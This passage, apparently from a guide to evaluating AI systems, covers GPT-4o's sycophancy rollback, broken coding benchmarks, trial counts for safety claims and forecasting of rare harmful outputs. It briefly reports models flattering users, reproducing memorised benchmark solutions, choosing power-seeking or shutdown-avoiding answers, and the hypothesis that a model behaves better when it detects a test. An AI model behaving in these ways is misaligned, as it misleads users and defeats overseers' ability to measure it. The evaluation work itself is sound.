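In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, but withdrew the update within days because it had made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through four kinds of check.

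Automated tests covered subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality, and the results generally looked good. Safety tests focused on harm by malicious users. Experienced staff tried the model by hand, and some reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new version and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The people who tried the update seemed to like it.

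None of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. A few testers were uneasy about the update, but managers released it because of favourable figures and positive signals from users. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

A larger A/B test would probably not have helped. OpenAI judged these tests partly by how often users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and had also used those clicks as a new reward in training the update. A model trained to earn approval will tend to earn it in a test, whether or not its answers are good for the user. Perkin-Elmer made a similar mistake with the Hubble mirror when it relied on the same faulty instrument to guide the polishing and check the result.

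Combining changes may also have contributed to the sycophancy. The update included new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data, and each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, so staff changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a short release can expose many people to a fault.

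In its May account, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to let behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, block a release even if the A/B results looked good. It planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, offer some updates to volunteers first, and publish the known limitations of small updates as well as large ones.

The sycophancy tests are the easiest of these changes to verify, but they address a failure that OpenAI already knows about. OpenAI's promise to let testers' doubts block a release could catch problems that nobody thought to test for. It will be harder to keep, because a vague doubt is easy to dismiss when users like the product, and some doubts will turn out to be wrong. Outsiders can now check some aspects of behaviour themselves. For example, Artificial Analysis runs AA-PersonalityBench, which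 scores models on 30 communication traits instead of on whether their answers are correct.

### When the tests are faulty

Even a detailed breakdown of results is unreliable if the tests reject correct answers or accept wrong ones. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming problems from open-source projects. For each one, the model receives a description of the problem and the code before the repair, and it passes if its new code satisfies tests it has not seen.

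In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these problems, chosen because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4 per cent), or 16 per cent of the full set. Some tests required a specific function name that the description never mentioned, and others checked for features nobody had requested. If no model could pass those 82 problems honestly, the highest possible honest score would be 83.6 per cent. The best score at the time was 80.9 per cent.

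The audit also found a fault that raises scores. All three models that OpenAI probed could reproduce parts of some problem descriptions or their solutions, which they must have seen in training. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. Because the errors pushed scores in both directions, nobody can correct an old score by adding a fixed number of points.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder set with 731 public problems. It then audited that set too, and withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 problems for review. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of them broken, and a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent of the whole set is broken. The engineers found that the tests for 9.4 per cent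 of all the problems checked too little, so an incomplete repair could pass.

The best score among leading models on the same 731 problems had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. If 30 per cent of the problems are broken, a model that passes 80.3 per cent must have passed broken problems that make up at least a tenth of the set. Each of those passes could reflect a weak test, a lucky guess or a solution the model had already seen.

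OpenAI has a commercial interest in how people score its models, but others have reached similar conclusions. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports an independent audit that found 15 to 24 per cent of the problems unsolvable. Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

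Tests outside programming have this problem too. Princeton HAL excludes 24 of the 50 original airline tasks in τ-bench because of errors such as answer keys that require an agent to cancel a flight against the airline's policy. An agent that follows the policy fails such tasks. An agent that breaks the rules can also pass, because τ-bench checks only the final records and the information given to the customer. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can pass after issuing a return without the customer's confirmation. The medication assistant's tests would have the same weakness if they compared the final order with the correct one but didn't check whether a pharmacist had approved it.

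### A checklist for reading a headline figure

1. Ask what counts as a success, and whether a dangerous failure lowers the figure more than a trivial one.
2. Compare the measure with the system's main job. If the system could meet the target and still be unable to do the job, ask for a test of the job itself.
3. Get the number of trials and failures in each important stratum, and find out whether the testers chose the strata before they saw the results.
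4. Ask how often the system succeeds on every one of several attempts at the same task, and whether rewording the request changes the result.
5. Find out whether the developer used the same measure, or the same test questions, to build or train the system.
6. Have someone who knows the work read a sample of the passes as well as the failures, to check the scoring.
7. Ask which tests the team cut or postponed, and whether they could have changed the figure.
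8. Speak to the people who used the system during testing, especially any who had doubts they couldn't put a number on.

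## Calculating how many trials a safety claim needs

A test record with no failures means little unless the reader knows how many trials it covers. If the medication assistant fails on average once in 2,000 requests, it has a 61 per cent chance of handling 1,000 test requests without a failure. Testers can calculate how much a clean record proves and how many trials a particular claim requires.

### The limit after a clean run

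Suppose that every trial has the same unknown probability of failure, p, and that the trials are independent, so the result of one does not change the chances in another. The chance of n clean trials in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 1,000 clean trials, the limit is about 3 failures in 1,000. The true failure rate could be far lower, even zero, but if it were above the limit, 1,000 clean trials in a row would happen less than one time in 20.

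To claim fewer than one failure in 10,000 requests, the hospital needs ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.9999 = 29,956 trials without a failure. At an invented price of $2 each, including checking the answer, they would cost about $60,000. The claim would cover only the mixture of requests the team sampled. Separate claims for the four languages would take 119,824 trials and cost about $240,000. A single run of 29,956 requests in the proportions of real use would include about 599 long conversations in Arabic. If none of those failed, the hospital could claim only a failure rate below one in 200 for such conversations.

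A good system can also fail this test. An assistant that fails once in 100,000 requests has a tenth of the failure rate the claim allows, but it still has a 26 per cent chance of failing at least once in 29,956 trials.

### What one failure costs

If the team allows one failure, it must count two ways of passing, a run with none and a run with exactly one:

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

Solving this and the similar equation for two failures gives the following requirements for a rate below one in 10,000.

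| Failures allowed | Trials needed | Cost at $2 each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,956 | $59,900 |
| 1 | about 47,440 | $94,900 |
| 2 | about 62,960 | $125,900 |

The team must choose a row before it starts. If it plans for no failures, sees one and then extends the run to 47,440 trials, the assistant gets two chances to pass. An assistant whose true failure rate is exactly one in 10,000 would then pass 7.6 per cent of the time instead of 5 per cent. Plans that choose later trials based on earlier results need different formulas.

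### One failure in a billion hours

Engineers often state safety requirements as a rate per hour. If failures occur at a constant average rate λ, the chance of none in T hours is e^(−λT), so a 95 per cent claim again needs T = 3/λ. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a requirement for civil airliners of less than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours. Testing to support that claim with 95 per cent confidence would take about three billion failure-free hours, or some 340,000 years on one unit. The requirement is reasonable, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft carries many critical systems.

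In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. On average, testers would wait 1.14 million years to see one failure if they tested a single unit, and 114 years if they tested 10,000. They then asked whether engineers could save time by repairing faults as they appeared and extrapolating from the decline in failures. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 per cent after the first repair to below 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

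Systems that people rarely use need fewer trials. A flight computer may process ten inputs a second, so it needs an extremely low failure rate per input. An emergency system that receives one input a day can tolerate a much higher rate per input, and if each test took a tenth of a second, the expected test time would fall to 1.3 years. But Butler and Finelli warn that slower systems usually take longer to process each input, and that testers need time to decide whether each answer is right.

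Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which treat a probability as a degree of belief and update it with new evidence. If observers start with no useful knowledge and see t₀ hours without failure, they should put the chance of surviving another t hours at t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, they should therefore put the chance of surviving another 1,000 at only 50%. Repairs also bring smaller gains as testing continues, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first. In one command and control system, total test time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

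### Driverless cars

The same arithmetic applies to road deaths. Human drivers in the United States cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars are no worse, a developer would need about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Showing that the cars are somewhat safer than people takes much longer, because the developer must measure a small difference between two low death rates. *Driving to Safety*, a report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, estimates that claims about deaths and injuries would require hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles, and concludes that test driving alone cannot provide the evidence.

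In an online discussion of the RAND report, *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?* (Bishop, 2016) proposed counting crashes, which are more common than deaths, since seat belts and air bags will still prevent many crashes from being fatal. Bishop read from RAND's graph that about a million miles would be enough, which 100 cars could drive in a year. Martyn Thomas (2016) added in the same discussion that the cars would have to meet the same range and frequency of conditions as human drivers. The proposal also assumes that driverless cars' crashes are no more deadly than human drivers' crashes. A car that has few minor collisions but occasionally fails to detect a pedestrian would have a low crash rate despite a high death rate.

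### Ways to reduce the testing, and what they assume

Engineers usually know something about a new system before they test it, so they could combine that evidence with the test results. Littlewood and Strigini accept this in principle but calculate that it rarely helps enough. After 1,000 hours of testing, an observer can give a system even odds of running for a million hours without failure only if they gave it roughly those odds before the test. A good record with earlier products seldom justifies such a belief. If a method has succeeded on all n past projects and the observer started with no opinion, the chance of success on the next is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2), or 92 per cent after ten projects.

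That formula assumes that the next case resembles the earlier ones, and nobody has a good measure of similarity for software. The Ariane 4 guidance unit had flown on 57 successful launches, so the formula would give a 98 per cent chance of success on the next. It does not account for the next rocket accelerating differently.

Redundancy could reduce the testing needed by much more, but the calculation depends on the redundant versions failing independently. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program, the system follows the majority, and each version gives a wrong answer once in a million runs. If the versions fail independently, at least two fail together in about three runs per trillion (3p², where p is each version's failure rate). At one run a second, the system would fail about once in 100 million hours, although testers had only needed to establish a rate of one in a million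 runs for each version. Butler and Finelli calculate that without independence, the chance of failure in an hour could be anything from zero to about 1 per cent.

Experiments contradict the independence assumption. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than would occur if the versions failed independently. Littlewood and Strigini attribute this partly to inputs that are hard for every programmer. They still think separate versions improve reliability, but by much less than the formula implies. A practical test also can't confirm independence in a very reliable system. If two versions fail together once in ten million hours, even a 100-year test will probably show no shared failure.

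Simulation can supply far more trials than real operation. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), returning to the subject after two decades in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agreed that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubts then concern the test equipment and the method of recognising wrong answers. If the program that marks the medication assistant's answers has the wrong limit for one drug, it will repeat the same mistake however many requests are simulated. Littlewood and Strigini also denied having set a fixed numerical limit on what engineers can prove, since the limit depends on the system, the evidence and the money available. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in all.

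Conservative Bayesian methods use a pessimistic interpretation of expert opinion. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, start from an expert's claim about a probability and include doubt about the claim in the calculation. Suppose an engineer is 95 per cent sure that the medication assistant fails no more than once in 10,000 requests. In the worst case, if she is wrong, the assistant always fails, so the chance of failure on the next request is about 5 per cent. A thousand trials without a failure rule out that case. The worst case is then that, if she is wrong, the assistant fails about once in 900 requests, and the chance of failure on the next request drops to at most 1.2 in 10,000.

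This calculation requires 1,000 trials instead of almost 30,000, though the result is an average over the engineer's beliefs, not a 95 per cent confidence limit. The number is lower because of her initial confidence, which nobody has tested. If engineers who say they are 95 per cent sure are right only 70 per cent of the time, the calculation is not conservative.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

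A tester who has found several kinds of failure can estimate the chance that the next trial will produce a new kind. This chance is about f₁/n, where f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once and n is the number of trials. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the estimate, and Good published it in 1953.

Suppose the medication assistant fails in 40 of 2,000 trials, and the team sorts the failures by kind.

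| Kind of failure | Times seen |
|---|---|
| Wrong units | 18 |
| Duplicate order | 11 |
| Out-of-date weight | 6 |
| Wrong ward | 2 |
| Order for another patient | 1 |
| Allergy ignored | 1 |
| Suspended drug never restarted | 1 |

Three kinds of failure appeared only once in the 2,000 trials, so the estimated chance that the next request will reveal a new kind is 3 ÷ 2,000, or about one in 670. This works because if we removed one trial at random, it would show a kind of failure absent from the rest only if it was one of the three trials that produced those failures.

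The estimate gives the combined probability of all the unseen kinds of failure, but not their number or how much harm they could do. It depends on how finely the team sorts the failures, because splitting "wrong units" by drug would create more kinds that appear exactly once and so raise the estimate. If no kind appeared exactly once, the estimate would be zero, which would be falsely reassuring after a short test.

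Software testers use the same idea in fuzzing, where they run a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to try to make it crash. They can count the paths that inputs take through the code instead of kinds of failure. If ten million random inputs have produced 50 paths seen only once, the next input has about a one in 200,000 chance of taking a new path. Testers can use this figure to decide whether to continue, and as a partial estimate of residual risk, since faults may lie on paths that no input has taken. The estimate is partial because a fault may also lie on a familiar path and need an unusual value to trigger it. Many fuzzers change how they generate inputs as they discover new paths, so their later inputs come from a different distribution and the simple formula no longer strictly applies. The inputs that users supply after release may also differ from those the fuzzer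 generated.

### Forecasting rare answers from language models

A developer may test a language model on thousands of requests and then release it to answer billions. If 1,000 test requests produce no harmful answer, the zero-failure bound still allows three million harmful answers in a billion. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to learn more from each request. The study was led by researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Because a model's answers to the same request vary, the researchers measured each request's probability of producing the harmful answer, which they call its elicitation probability. They did this even when the probability was far too low for the answer to appear in an ordinary test.

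The method has four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test request.
2. Convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to the number of requests expected after release, and convert the score back to a probability.

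In an invented example, the riskiest request in every 100 has a 10⁻⁸ probability of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest in every 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The tenfold increase in requests halved the exponent. If this pattern continues, the riskiest request in 10,000 will have a probability of 10⁻², and the riskiest in 100,000 will have a probability of 10⁻¹. A model that may never have given a harmful answer during testing could therefore receive a request after release that produces one a tenth of the time.

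For the main experiments, a version of Claude trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers used samples of 100, 500 or 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some must have been off by much more. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the straight-line method.

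Jones and colleagues also tested whether different standing instructions would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose answers such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown in multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for forecasts based on the bell curve. When no instruction in the sample had made the bad answer more likely than not, which is when a developer would most need a forecast, the errors were 14 and 18 points respectively.

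Most of the experiments on dangerous substances measured the probability of one fixed sentence, because a computer can calculate this without generating many answers. A model could give the same information in other words, so *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) treats the fixed sentence as a limitation and proposes methods that need less computation to estimate the probability of any harmful answer. Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller check, sampling at least 100 answers to a request and looking for a telling keyword. The average error in this check was only 0.17 orders of magnitude.

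None of the experiments forecast more than a thousandfold increase in requests, and the test requests always came from the same source as the later ones. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) explain in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that this may not be enough, because the forecast assumes that the line stays straight beyond the sample and that the sample includes the most dangerous kinds of request. If one request in 10,000 uses an unusual attack, a sample of 1,000 will probably miss it, but a million later requests will include about 100 such attacks.

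Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecast on real prompts that a public collection had marked as toxic, measuring the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast underestimated the risk for all eleven models. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, a forecast made from 250 prompts for 2,050 others was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low. Underestimates are dangerous because a developer could approve a release based on them. The study covers one unpleasant but mild behaviour in models of up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), so it does not show that forecasts for other harms would err the same way.

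The two researchers suggest changing the model rather than the forecasting method. They trained models so that their highest risk scores followed the line more closely, which cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training cut the error by a factor of 3.2. They acknowledge that training against a risk score can make the score unreliable, because a model may learn to lower it without becoming safer.

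Small samples can also mislead people about the pattern of extreme results. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) measured how perturbing a model's internal inputs affected the spread of its most toxic replies. A pilot with 2,000 prompts showed a clear effect and passed a standard check, but the effect shrank about thirtyfold with 30,000 prompts. After Zhou corrected for the fact that toxicity scores cannot exceed 1, the extremes looked fairly close to the pattern that Jones and colleagues assume. This gives some support to the straight line, but Zhou scored the toxicity of replies, not the probability of a harmful one.

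### Reaching rare failures in stages

Testers can also approach a rare failure step by step. They run a set of prompts, keep the worst tenth, generate variations that are at least as bad, keep the worst tenth of those, and repeat. Four rounds reach behaviour with a probability of about one in 10,000 (0.1⁴) without 10,000 trials. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to estimate how often 12 models produce extremely long answers, in some cases from as few as 200 trials. A program assembled the prompts from fragments of text according to a mathematical rule. The researchers say the results allow comparisons between models but do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

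Probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion are even harder to estimate. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, compared methods for doing so on very small language models. Methods that searched for inputs that caused the rare output often found none, so they estimated zero. Another method combined parts of the model's internal activity as if they were independent, and tended to overestimate the probability. For a safety decision, an overestimate may be better than an underestimate, though it can lead testers to look for failures that hardly ever happen.

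### When the formulas fail

Dependent trials make a test look larger than it is. If the hospital's 29,956 trials consist of about 2,996 requests repeated ten times each, and the wording of a request determines whether it fails, the team has only 2,996 independent trials. The upper limit is then one failure in 1,000, ten times the rate claimed. Repeating a request still helps measure how consistently the assistant handles it, but does not replace testing a variety of requests.

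Each change to the software restarts the count of trials. A repair may introduce a fault worse than the one it removes, and Littlewood and Strigini say that the only apparent way to gain confidence in a repair is to run the software for a long time without seeing a failure. If the supplier updates the language model every month, supporting a new claim each time would cost the hospital about $719,000 a year. The team could reuse old results if it had good evidence that an update left the relevant behaviour unchanged, but the GPT-4o update shows how changes that each look beneficial can cause trouble when combined.

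A failure rate also applies only to the mixture of inputs on which it was measured. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to measure reliability in one environment and convert it to another. If the hospital opens a children's ward after testing only adult requests, the failure-free test record sets no upper limit on the failure rate for children.

Trials do not represent real use if the model recognises them as tests, even if every request is realistic. Suppose the assistant behaves more carefully whenever it detects a test, and it detects 99 per cent of them. Only about 300 of the 29,956 trials then show how it behaves in real use, and the upper limit on its failure rate rises from one in 10,000 to one in 100. The team would not know to make this correction, because it cannot see which trials the model recognised. If the model recognises them all, no number of failure-free trials can set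 an upper limit on its failure rate after release.

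## Dividing a limited test budget

A team that cannot afford every trial has to choose which ones to run, and the best choice depends on what it wants to learn. Suppose the hospital can pay for 200 trials of the medication assistant. As before, the assistant fails in 40 per cent of long conversations in Arabic, which make up 2 per cent of requests, and in about 0.2 per cent of all others.

### Choosing the aim

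| Aim | Trials with long conversations in Arabic | Trials with other requests |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the overall failure rate | 36 | 164 |
| Show that each stratum fails less than 5 per cent of the time | at least 59 | at least 59 |
| Find as many failures as possible | nearly all | a few |

When a release threshold applies to each stratum, the number of trials needed does not depend on the stratum's size. Either stratum needs 59 trials without a failure to support a 95 per cent claim. The team can stop testing a stratum at the first failure, because the assistant has then missed the threshold. At a 40 per cent failure rate, that failure will probably come within two or three trials.

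Testing 200 long conversations in Arabic will find about 80 failures, while testing 200 requests sampled in proportion to real use will find about two. But the 80 may all come from one fault, and the team will learn nothing about the other 98 per cent of requests. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) treats finding any failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure as separate tasks.

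### Estimating a failure rate

The Neyman rule, which dates from 1934, gives the most precise estimate of an overall average for a fixed number of trials. It divides the trials among strata in proportion to W × S, where W is the stratum's share of requests and S is the standard deviation of its results. For pass-or-fail results, S = √(p(1 − p)), where p is the stratum's failure rate. S is largest when half the trials fail, and zero when all pass or all fail.

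| Stratum | W | p | S | W × S | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long conversations in Arabic | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.490 | 0.0098 | 36 |
| All other requests | 0.98 | 0.002 | 0.045 | 0.0442 | 164 |

Sampling in proportion to real use would put only four trials in the first stratum. The team estimates the overall failure rate by multiplying each stratum's rate by W and adding the results. The standard error, which measures the typical error in this estimate, is the square root of the sum of W²S²/n over the strata, where n is the number of trials in each. It is 0.38 percentage points under the Neyman rule and 0.58 under proportional sampling, which would need about 466 trials to reach 0.38.

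If trials in one stratum cost more, the team divides W × S by the square root of the cost per trial (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026, *TS-Neyman*). Conversations that cost four times as much to run and check should therefore be sampled half as intensively.

The rule needs a first guess of the failure rates the team is trying to measure. A rough guess is often good enough. If the team guesses 10 per cent instead of 40 for long conversations in Arabic, it will run 24 of them and the standard error will rise only to 0.39 points.

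A small pilot can do more harm than a rough guess. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory of AI evaluation, describes a two-step procedure in which testers run a few trials of each question, estimate S from them and use the estimates to allocate the rest of the budget. If the hospital starts with ten ordinary requests, there is a 98 per cent chance that all ten pass. The estimate of S is then zero, and the rule gives no further trials to ordinary requests, which make up 98 per cent of real use. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites a proof that a small pilot can make the Neyman rule less efficient than an equal split. In Morikawa and colleagues' experiments, methods that relied on a sparse pilot could have errors more than ten times as large. Their method allows for uncertainty about S, and on real data it reduced the mean squared error by roughly 7 to 14 per cent compared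 with an equal split. A simpler precaution is to set a minimum number of trials for every stratum.

The first guess can also come from a smaller model. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a smaller model answer each question ten times, grouped the questions by how much its answers varied, and used its consistency in each group to decide how many of the larger model's answers experts should mark. This reduced the marking by an average of 22.9 per cent at the same precision, not counting the cost of running the smaller model. They also added a constant to every estimate of S, which kept any group from being sampled more than 1.67 times as intensively as another and so limited how much the guess could help or harm.

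According to *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), proportional sampling gives the tightest guarantee that makes no assumption about how results vary within a stratum. Because it assumes so little, the guarantee has a wide margin. With 200 trials, the 95 per cent margin is 8.7 percentage points under proportional sampling and 9.4 under the Neyman split, so neither could show that the assistant fails less than 2 per cent of the time.

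### Separating the effects of several factors

A team may know that the assistant fails without knowing which condition is responsible. Designed experiments vary several factors at once in a balanced pattern, so every trial helps to measure every factor. Suppose the hospital wants to compare two languages, two conversation lengths and two filter versions. If it runs 25 trials in each of the eight combinations, it can compare 100 trials in Arabic with 100 in English, and it can use the same 200 trials to compare 100 with 100 for length and for filter version. If it uses the same number of trials to change one factor at a time from a baseline, each of the four set-ups gets 50 trials, so every comparison is only 50 with 50.

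The balanced design also reveals interactions. In the medication assistant, a long conversation adds almost 40 percentage points to the failure rate in Arabic and nothing in English. Tests that started from a short English request and changed one factor at a time would show no effect of either language or length.

Testers can save money by running a chosen fraction of the combinations, but then they cannot tell some effects apart. Here is one half of the eight combinations.

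| Language | Length | Filter | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | short | new | 0.2% |
| English | long | old | 0.2% |
| Arabic | short | old | 0.2% |
| Arabic | long | new | 40% |

In this table, the new filter has an average failure rate of 20.1 per cent and the old one 0.2 per cent, although the filter makes no difference. The apparent effect comes from the interaction between language and length. Statisticians call this confusion of effects aliasing. The four tests form a covering array because they include every pair of values, which shows that covering combinations and measuring their effects are separate goals.

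Testing a larger fraction of the possible combinations can separate more effects. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) describes an experiment on small language models with five design features, each switched on or off. The researchers trained models with 16 of the 32 combinations, twice each, and chose the 16 so that they could separate the five single effects and ten pairwise effects from one another. Effects that need three or more features remain mixed with these, and two large effects in opposite directions could cancel and look like no effect.

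The method also works with people. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026) describes ENACT, a trial of six changes to the feedback that accompanies national clinical audits. Researchers randomly assigned 638 clinicians, managers and audit staff to 32 of the 64 possible combinations. They wanted to choose promising changes for later trials in real use, which is a sensible purpose for a fractional design.

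For AI agents, repetition matters as well as balance. *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026) reports a full design that ran each of 144 combinations of six factors once. The paper leaves repeated runs to later work, so it has no direct measure of how much an agent's results vary between identical runs. Designed experiments are also poor at finding rare failures, because 25 trials of a combination that fails once in 500 runs will usually show no failures.

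### Finding serious failures with Thompson sampling

A team looking for failures can use early results to decide what to run next. Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, balances repeating scenarios that have failed against trying ones that nobody has tested much. The version that Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, use also takes account of how serious a failure would be:

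1. Give each scenario a fixed impact score. Theirs are 5 if the task involves an irreversible action, 4 for a change that needs payment or confirmation, 3 for other changes and 1 for looking something up.
2. For each scenario, keep a probability distribution over its possible failure rates. At the start, every rate from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely.
3. Draw one failure rate at random from each scenario's distribution and multiply it by the impact score.
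4. Run the scenario with the highest product.
5. Update that scenario's distribution with the result, and return to step 3 until the money runs out.

After f failures in n trials, the average of a scenario's distribution is (f + 1) ÷ (n + 2). An untested scenario with an impact of 5 has an average product of 2.5. If it passes ten trials without failing, the average product falls to 0.42, but an occasional high draw will still select it for another trial. A look-up task with an impact of 1 that has failed all three of its trials has an average product of 0.8, so the method will rarely choose it while more serious scenarios remain uncertain.

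Maji and Ghose Chowdhury also tried a version that learns from features of the scenarios, such as whether a task involves a payment. If payment tasks keep failing, it raises its estimate of the failure rate for payment tasks that nobody has run. The researchers compared the methods using 824 recorded trials of an agent built on GPT-4o, covering 70 airline customer-service scenarios, most of them from τ-bench. When a method chose a scenario, it received one of the recorded results instead of running a new trial. They repeated this process 30 times with the results in a different order.

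| Trials allowed | Uniform | Simple risk rule | Thompson sampling with features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 24.9% | 82.1% | 86.1% |
| 100 | 26.4% | 81.3% | 79.7% |
| 300 | 37.0% | 82.5% | 90.1% |
| 700 | 81.2% | 99.9% | 99.7% |

Each percentage is a method's total of failures found, weighted by impact, as a share of the highest total possible if all the results were known in advance. Nine times in ten, the simple rule picks the scenario with the highest impact score times observed failure rate, and otherwise it picks at random. It achieved most of the gain at 50 trials, so a small team could start with a spreadsheet. Much of the improvement came from avoiding the 24 scenarios that never failed, which took up 34 per cent of the uniform plan's first 50 trials but under 3 per cent of those chosen by Thompson sampling.

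The result is less impressive than it looks because failures were common in this collection. The study's cost figures imply that the uniform plan found about 22 failures in its 50 trials, and Thompson sampling about 44. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how well Thompson sampling would find failures that happen once in 1,000 trials, when most scenarios would pass every time and leave the method no failures to learn from.

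The score also counts a repeated failure as a new discovery. The uniform plan runs each scenario once before repeating any, so its 22 failures came from 22 different scenarios. Thompson sampling's 44 could have come from far fewer, since the recordings include up to 17 trials of the same scenario. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury acknowledge that finding more failures does not necessarily mean finding more varied ones. A team that wants a list of faults to repair should give full credit only for the first failure of each kind.

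Faulty tests can also waste the budget, because a method that follows failures will keep returning to a task whose answer key is wrong. The study used the 50 original τ-bench airline tasks unchanged, including the 24 that Princeton HAL excludes. Testers should check the first few failures in each scenario by hand before spending more money there.

The evidence also comes from one kind of customer service and one fairly old model. The fixed impact scores would be dangerous in a hospital. A request to read an order would score 1, but if the assistant read out the wrong allergy, a doctor could act on it and the patient could die.

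### Weighting results and searching for accidents

Importance sampling lets a team concentrate on inputs likely to cause failures and still estimate the overall failure rate. Testers sample suspicious inputs more often than they occur in real use, then weight each failure by P ÷ Q, where P is the input's probability in real use and Q is its probability in the test.

Suppose the hospital runs 100 long conversations in Arabic and 100 other requests. Each failure in the first group has a weight of 0.02 ÷ 0.5 = 0.04, and each in the second a weight of 0.98 ÷ 0.5 = 1.96. On average, the first group will have 40 failures and the second 0.2, so the estimate is (40 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 1.96) ÷ 200, or 1 per cent, which matches the true rate.

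The method can go badly wrong if testers rarely choose inputs that fail. If only 1 per cent of the trials are other requests, each failure among them has a weight of 98 and adds 49 percentage points to the estimate. Liu and colleagues found this kind of instability when they used a smaller model's uncertainty to choose questions for a larger one. If Q excludes some failing inputs, the estimate will be too low however many trials the team runs.

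Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, had a program learn Q from failures. They took nine school mathematics problems, made about 100,000 versions of each by changing names and numbers, and tested three fairly small language models. The program first chose versions at random and recorded which names and numbers appeared in the failures. It chose those more often in the next round, and repeated this process for ten rounds. It always chose some versions at random so that no weight could become too large.

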